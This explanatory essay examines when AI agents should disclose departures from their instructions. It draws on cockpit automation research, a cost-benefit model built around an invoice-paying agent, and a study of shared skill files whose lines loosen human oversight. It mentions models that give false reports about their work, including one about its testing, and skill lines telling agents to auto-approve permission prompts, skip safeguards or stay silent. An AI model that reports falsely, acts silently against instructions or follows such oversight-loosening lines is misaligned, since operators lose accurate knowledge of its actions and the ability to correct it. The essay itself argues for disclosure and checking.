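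A comparable experiment would give developers the same task and the same finished code, which would depart from the agreed plan in one way. One group would get no report of the departure, a second would get a line in a long activity log, a third would get a sentence at the top of the agent's summary, and a fourth would get a false statement that the agent had followed the plan. The researchers would count how many developers in each group found the departure before accepting the work. They would also need tasks with no departure, to see how often developers raised false alarms.

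Such a study need not be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions who find the departure. If 30% find it without a report and 60% with one, *n* is about 40, or 160 people for all four groups. If the report raises the proportion only to 40%, each group needs more than 350. As in a fair test of a new cockpit alert, participants should also complete a run of uneventful tasks first, so that the reports are no longer a novelty.

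## When should an AI agent disclose a departure?

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to pay all the invoices in a folder. Two of them look like the same bill sent twice, so the agent pays one and withholds the other. The owner would probably not want to pay twice, and the agent may have done her a favour. The case for telling her about it has five steps:

1. An agent that serves what its operator wants will sometimes depart from the literal instruction.
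2. The operator makes plans on the belief that the agent followed the instruction.
3. If the agent doesn't disclose the departure, that belief is false.
4. Actions based on the false belief can do harm.
5. The agent's good intentions don't change any of this.

The first step holds because people give instructions without foreseeing every case. An agent could avoid departures by always following instructions literally, but it would pay the duplicate bill. Literal obedience can also be dangerous. Inagaki (2005) points out in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that the computer at Nagoya was carrying out the pilot's accidental go-around command when it worked against his push on the control wheel. An agent could also ask first, and if the owner agreed to withhold payment, there would be no departure to disclose.

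The second step is the weakest, because not every operator relies on the literal instruction. If the owner had told the agent to use its judgement about anything odd, she would not assume it had paid every bill. A developer who reads every line of code an agent writes learns what it did from the code. How often operators rely on the instruction is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task.

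The third step is nearly true by definition. The owner might still discover the missing payment from her bank statement, but perhaps only after she has acted on the belief that it was made. The fourth step is only that harm is possible. The owner might assure the supplier that she has paid both bills. If the second bill was genuine, the supplier could stop deliveries.

The last step is right about the harm that comes from a false belief, because that harm depends on what the owner thinks happened, not on why the agent did it. Boeing meant MCAS to help pilots, but that intention didn't help the crews understand what was moving the tail. Good intentions can still make the departure better. A helpful agent that never reports anything might serve the owner better overall than one that pays every duplicate. The argument compares a disclosed departure with the same departure kept quiet, so it doesn't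 show that agents should never depart. It also leaves out the time a notice takes from the owner.

### How much the machine has to tell

Engineers have long ranked automated systems partly by how much the systems must tell the people in charge. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. At the lower levels, the computer only offers or recommends options. From level 6 upwards, it can act without approval, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what it tells the human afterwards.

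In 1997, Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and his colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces an action and carries it out immediately. They wanted to prevent automation surprises in emergencies. Inagaki's *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation", 2018) gives the examples in the table, except the one at level 8, which comes from teaching slides by Mutlu.

| Level | What the machine does | Example | What the invoice agent would do |
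|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts only if the human approves | A possible future system that steers an airliner away from another once the pilot presses a button | Ask whether to withhold the second bill |
| 6 | Acts unless the human objects in time | An Airbus A350 that counts down to an emergency descent | Withhold it in an hour unless the owner objects |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and acts at once | A train that sounds an alarm and brakes before a stop signal | Withhold it and send a notice immediately |
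| 7 | Acts, then always informs | A car that brakes by itself and displays a message once it has stopped | List the withheld bill in its report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only if asked | Apps that update in the background | Mention the bill only if the owner asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if it decides to | A computer that installs updates without any message | Mention the bill only if it judges the matter important |

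Inagaki's example of a computer at level 9 was his own. He was answering urgent email when the letters he typed stopped appearing. He suspected a wrong keyboard setting, found no message explaining the problem, and moved to another computer. About ten minutes later, he saw that his words had appeared on the first computer's screen and worked out that it had been updating its software. He writes that designers don't normally choose level 8 or above for a computer meant to be a person's teammate, but that a poor interface can raise it to that level by accident.

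ChatGPT's router was at level 8 when users complained about it in September 2025, and Claude's current fallbacks are at level 7.

A level 7 system can inform the operator without interrupting them with a message. Inagaki gives the example of the Boeing 777 and 787. If one engine fails during take-off, the aircraft moves the rudder by itself to stop the nose swinging. The rudder pedals move with it, so the pilots can feel that it is correcting, and in which direction. The captain of the China Airlines 747 felt nothing similar, because his hands were off the control wheel.

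The scale has two weaknesses as a guide to disclosure. It covers whether the machine informs people, but not whether they notice. The Asiana pilots, for example, missed the "HOLD" label. It also combines freedom to act and openness in a single ranking, which implies that a more independent machine must disclose less. Shneiderman (2020) separates automation from human control and urges designers to aim for high levels of both. For example, an agent can have wide freedom to deal with odd invoices and still report every one it withholds.

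### What a notice is worth

A notice can help the owner in two ways. It corrects her belief before she acts on it, and it lets her catch the agent's mistake if the bill was genuine. Sending the notice pays if

*r* × [*q* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *v*] > *c*

where

- *r* is the chance that she reads it in time,
- *q* is the chance that she would otherwise rely on the payment,
- *h* is the harm that would result,
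- *p* is the chance that the agent was right to withhold the bill,
- *v* is the value of catching its mistake if it was wrong, and
- *c* is the cost of the notice, mainly her time.

Take some invented numbers. Let *r* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2, *h* = £500, *p* = 0.9, *v* = £200 and *c* = £2. The notice is then worth

0.5 × [0.2 × £500 + 0.1 × £200] = 0.5 × £120 = £60

which is thirty times its cost. At these values, it would pay even if the owner read only one such notice in 50.

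The formula adds the two gains, but they may overlap. The owner's reliance can do some harm even if the agent was right. For example, if she believes that both payments have gone out, she might put off another bill to avoid an overdraft and incur a late fee. But if her reliance does harm only when the bill was genuine, the first gain has to be multiplied by the chance that it was genuine, which is 0.1.

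| Change to the example | Value of the notice |
|---|---|
| None | £60 |
| The agent is certain to be right (*p* = 1) | £50 |
| Relying on the payment does harm only if the agent was wrong | £15 |
| The notice is a line in a log that the owner reads one time in 50 (*r* = 0.02) | £2.40 |

An agent that withholds a bill presumably believes the bill is a duplicate, so it may overestimate *p*. In this example, most of the gain from sending the notice comes from correcting the owner's belief, so an overestimate hardly matters, and even an agent that considered itself infallible should send the notice.

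Now suppose the agent pays the bills in order of due date, although the owner listed them by supplier. All the payments go out the same afternoon. If there is one chance in 1,000 that she relies on the order, at a cost of £50, and one in 100 that the agent's order was a mistake worth £1 to catch, then the notice is worth

0.5 × [0.001 × £50 + 0.01 × £1] = £0.03

or three pence, and sending it would waste £2 of her time. The change belongs in a log, where it costs her nothing unless she goes looking for it. That is disclosure at level 8, and it is good enough here.

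The agent has to judge which departures are trivial, and it may not know the owner's plans. She might have promised to pay one supplier first, for example. It is safer for the owner or the developer to decide in advance which departures always need a notice, such as those that change who gets paid, delete something or send a message to another person. The agent would then judge only the rest.

The notice should meet Inagaki's requirements for an interface, which are that people can recognise what the automation intends, understand why, share its picture of the situation and know its limits. "Task completed with one exception" meets none of these. A useful notice would say that the agent did not pay the second bill, that the amount and date match a bill it did pay, that it has not checked with the supplier, and that the owner can reply to release the payment.

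### When there is no time to ask

An agent that waits for permission in an emergency may act too late. Inagaki's example is the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend, and then lost track of their position. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they pulled up and applied full thrust, but they forgot to retract the brakes and hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the automation could have prevented the accident by retracting them. Hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so retracting the brakes would have done what the pilots now intended, although they had not commanded it.

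He would let machines take such life-saving actions if the people in charge had approved them in advance. F-16 pilots accept automatic ground-collision avoidance on those terms. How long the machine should wait depends on the danger. When an A350 suddenly loses cabin pressure, the computer warns the pilots and counts down for about ten seconds. If they neither cancel the warning nor take manual control, the aircraft moves sideways, away from any traffic directly below, and descends. If waiting even two or three seconds would be too long, the machine has to act as it gives the warning.

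An emergency is therefore a good reason for an agent to act without asking first, but rarely a reason to leave the action unreported afterwards. At Cali, the pilots would not have had time to read a message about the speedbrakes before the aircraft reached the mountain. If the aircraft had cleared it, they would have needed to know the speedbrakes' position to plan their next descent.

Unlike aircraft, software agents can also do nothing for a while. If the invoices aren't due until Friday, withholding the suspicious one for an hour while the owner decides does almost no harm. Delay is more harmful if, say, the agent finds customers' card details on a public web page. It might reasonably take the page down first, then tell the owner at once so that she doesn't send more customers to it.

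### Too many notices

Each notice takes attention away from the others, as alerts for every mode change would in a cockpit. The invoice formula understates this problem because it counts only the time each notice takes, not its effect on other notices.

Suppose the owner reads five notices a day, chosen at random, and one notice that day concerns the withheld bill. If the agent sends five or fewer, she will certainly read that one, and it is worth the full £120. If it sends 50, the chance falls to one in ten and the value to £12, so the 45 extra notices cost her an expected £108. People don't choose at random, and a good subject line would help, but the owner would also learn that the agent's notices are usually unimportant.

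The agent can reduce the number of disclosures by checking what it can first. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that decides whether an agent should question its user. The prompt allows one short question at a time, about what the user wants, and rules out questions that the agent could answer with its tools. The invoice agent could follow the same rule by comparing both bills with the delivery records before contacting the owner. If the records showed two deliveries, it would pay both bills and have nothing to report. If they showed one, the agent would be more certain that one bill was a duplicate, but the owner would still believe that the agent had paid everything.

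The agent can also group its disclosures into one report at the end of the job, with the departures at the top and the routine payments below, so that it interrupts the owner only once. This is too slow for a departure that she might act on in the next ten minutes, so the agent needs some idea of when she will rely on the work, as well as whether she will.

### Reports that may be false

A rule that agents must disclose departures is of little use if their reports can't be trusted. Under developers' published rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, models should refuse openly rather than quietly deliver less than was asked. But models can give false reports, as Claude Mythos 5 did about its testing.

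An agent does much more damage by wrongly reporting that it paid every bill than by wrongly reporting that it withheld a payment. If it wrongly reports a withheld payment, the owner checks, finds the payment and loses a few minutes. A false report that every bill was paid gives her more reason to rely on the payments than no report would, which raises *q* in the formula. If *q* rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and the other numbers stayed the same, her expected loss from relying on the payment would rise from £100 to £300.

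A better check uses a record that the agent doesn't write. Ordinary accounting software could compare the invoices in the folder with the bank's list of payments and find 40 invoices but only 39 payments. The Royal Majesty's position alarm lacked the separate source that such a comparison needs. An agent that reviews its own summary to confirm that it followed the instruction has much the same weakness.

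Such a check can find a missing payment but not the reason for it, and many tasks have nothing as simple to count. If the owner had asked for a fair summary of a contract, no bank record would show that the agent had left out a clause. Because of this objection, operators should limit how much they rely on disclosure, especially for work that is hard to check. But the objection doesn't justify silence, because an agent that sometimes reports falsely is no safer to leave unsupervised when it reports nothing.

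### Where the cockpit comparison fails

An airliner has a finite list of modes, but an agent told to pay invoices does not. It could withhold a bill, pay part of it, pay it early, email the supplier to query it or update the supplier's bank details from a letter in the folder. Designers can't label each departure in advance or search every combination the way Rushby did with the autopilot. They can specify broad classes of action that always need a notice. For anything else, the agent has to compare what it did with what the operator asked for, and it may misread the request.

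AI agent users also differ from pilots, who train on their aircraft, take regular tests and sit in front of the displays. Inagaki warned against assuming that private car drivers have comparable knowledge or continual training, and most people who use an AI agent have had no training in it. They may also be asleep or in a meeting while it works. Even the professional developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents.

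A signal that lasts a few seconds is no use to someone who comes back three hours later. The notice has to stay visible until the owner sees it, preferably where she will make her next decision. If the agent put a red mark beside the unpaid bill in her accounts, she would see it when she looked up the payment, even if she never opened the agent's report. The delay can also make the surprise worse. An aircraft that has stopped following its route soon moves visibly away from it, but an unpaid bill looks the same every day, so the owner may not notice the problem until the supplier telephones.

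The third difference, which favours the agent, is that it can explain itself. Many of the 747-400 pilots who looked at the label "VNAV ALT" did not act on it. An agent can state in a full sentence what it has done and what will happen next, and the operator can ask questions. This should help people who notice a message but don't know what it implies. However, a fluent explanation may convince the operator even if it is wrong, which is a risk that a mode label doesn't carry.

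The comparison with cockpit automation is therefore a more reliable guide to how people behave than to which remedies will work. The finding that people act on what they believe the automation is doing, and often miss small signals that they are wrong, applies to AI agents too. But flashing labels, vibrating wristbands and mode training were designed for problems specific to cockpits, so designers of AI agents will need to test their own remedies.

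### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Many agents already work under instructions to ask or report less. These instructions often come from skills, reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as releasing a new version of a program. People share and copy skills widely, so one line can affect many agents. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public collections of code. They searched for phrases such as "without asking", labelled 2,097 of the matching lines by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

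They estimated that 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000, contain at least one line that loosens human oversight. Lines that tighten it are more common and appear in 16.9%. The table shows five of the nine ways the lines affected oversight.

| What the line affects | Example that loosens oversight | Share of loosening lines | Share of tightening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Run a command with a setting that answers "yes" to every prompt | 33.9% | 2.4% |
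| Confirmation | Proceed without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep going until the work is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Skip the checks on new code | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Reporting | Do not announce each saved change | 4.5% | 11.3% |

Most of the loosening lines tell the agent not to ask, which still allows it to tell the user afterwards. Few tell it not to report. Loosening lines made up 13.3% of the phrases Sanko and Tian examined and tightening lines 36.4%, and instructions to report outnumbered instructions not to by about seven to one. But among the loosening lines in the 500 most-copied phrases, reporting was the most common category, at 22.6% when weighted by the number of files the phrases appear in.

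A skill's instruction not to report doesn't determine what the operator expects, because someone else wrote it and she may have installed the skill without reading it. If she expects the agent to tell her before it publishes something, its silence will mislead her as much as if the instruction didn't exist.

People who copy a skill rarely correct this. Sanko and Tian found that 93.4% of edited copies left the original's oversight instructions unchanged. But 100 groups of near-identical skills accounted for 23% of all the copies that contained a line loosening oversight, so changing the originals of those groups could have a large effect. Security scanners are less help because they look for malicious code. The better of two scanners found 46% of the loosening lines in a test set, and 23% of its warnings were about lines that tightened oversight. The AI model that the scanners used found 61%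 when Sanko and Tian asked it directly about oversight, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

These figures describe what the skills contain and don't measure how agents behave. An agent may ignore a loosening line, or the software around it may require approval anyway. The count of 88,000 is also rough, because the classifier makes mistakes in both directions and the phrase search found only about a third of the loosening lines by Sanko and Tian's estimate (range 14% to 75%). They also counted some instructions that hardly affect oversight, such as not stopping at the first failed test.

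Many of the lines are sensible. A programmer whose agent saves 40 small changes in an afternoon doesn't want 40 announcements, and the changes belong in a log. But 70.1% of the loosening lines had no conditions. "Do not announce each saved change" covers the 39 routine changes and also the one in which the agent abandoned the agreed plan. Sanko and Tian suggest adding a few words to limit when such a line applies, for example only during automated tests. A line about announcements could make an exception for any change that departs from the user's request.
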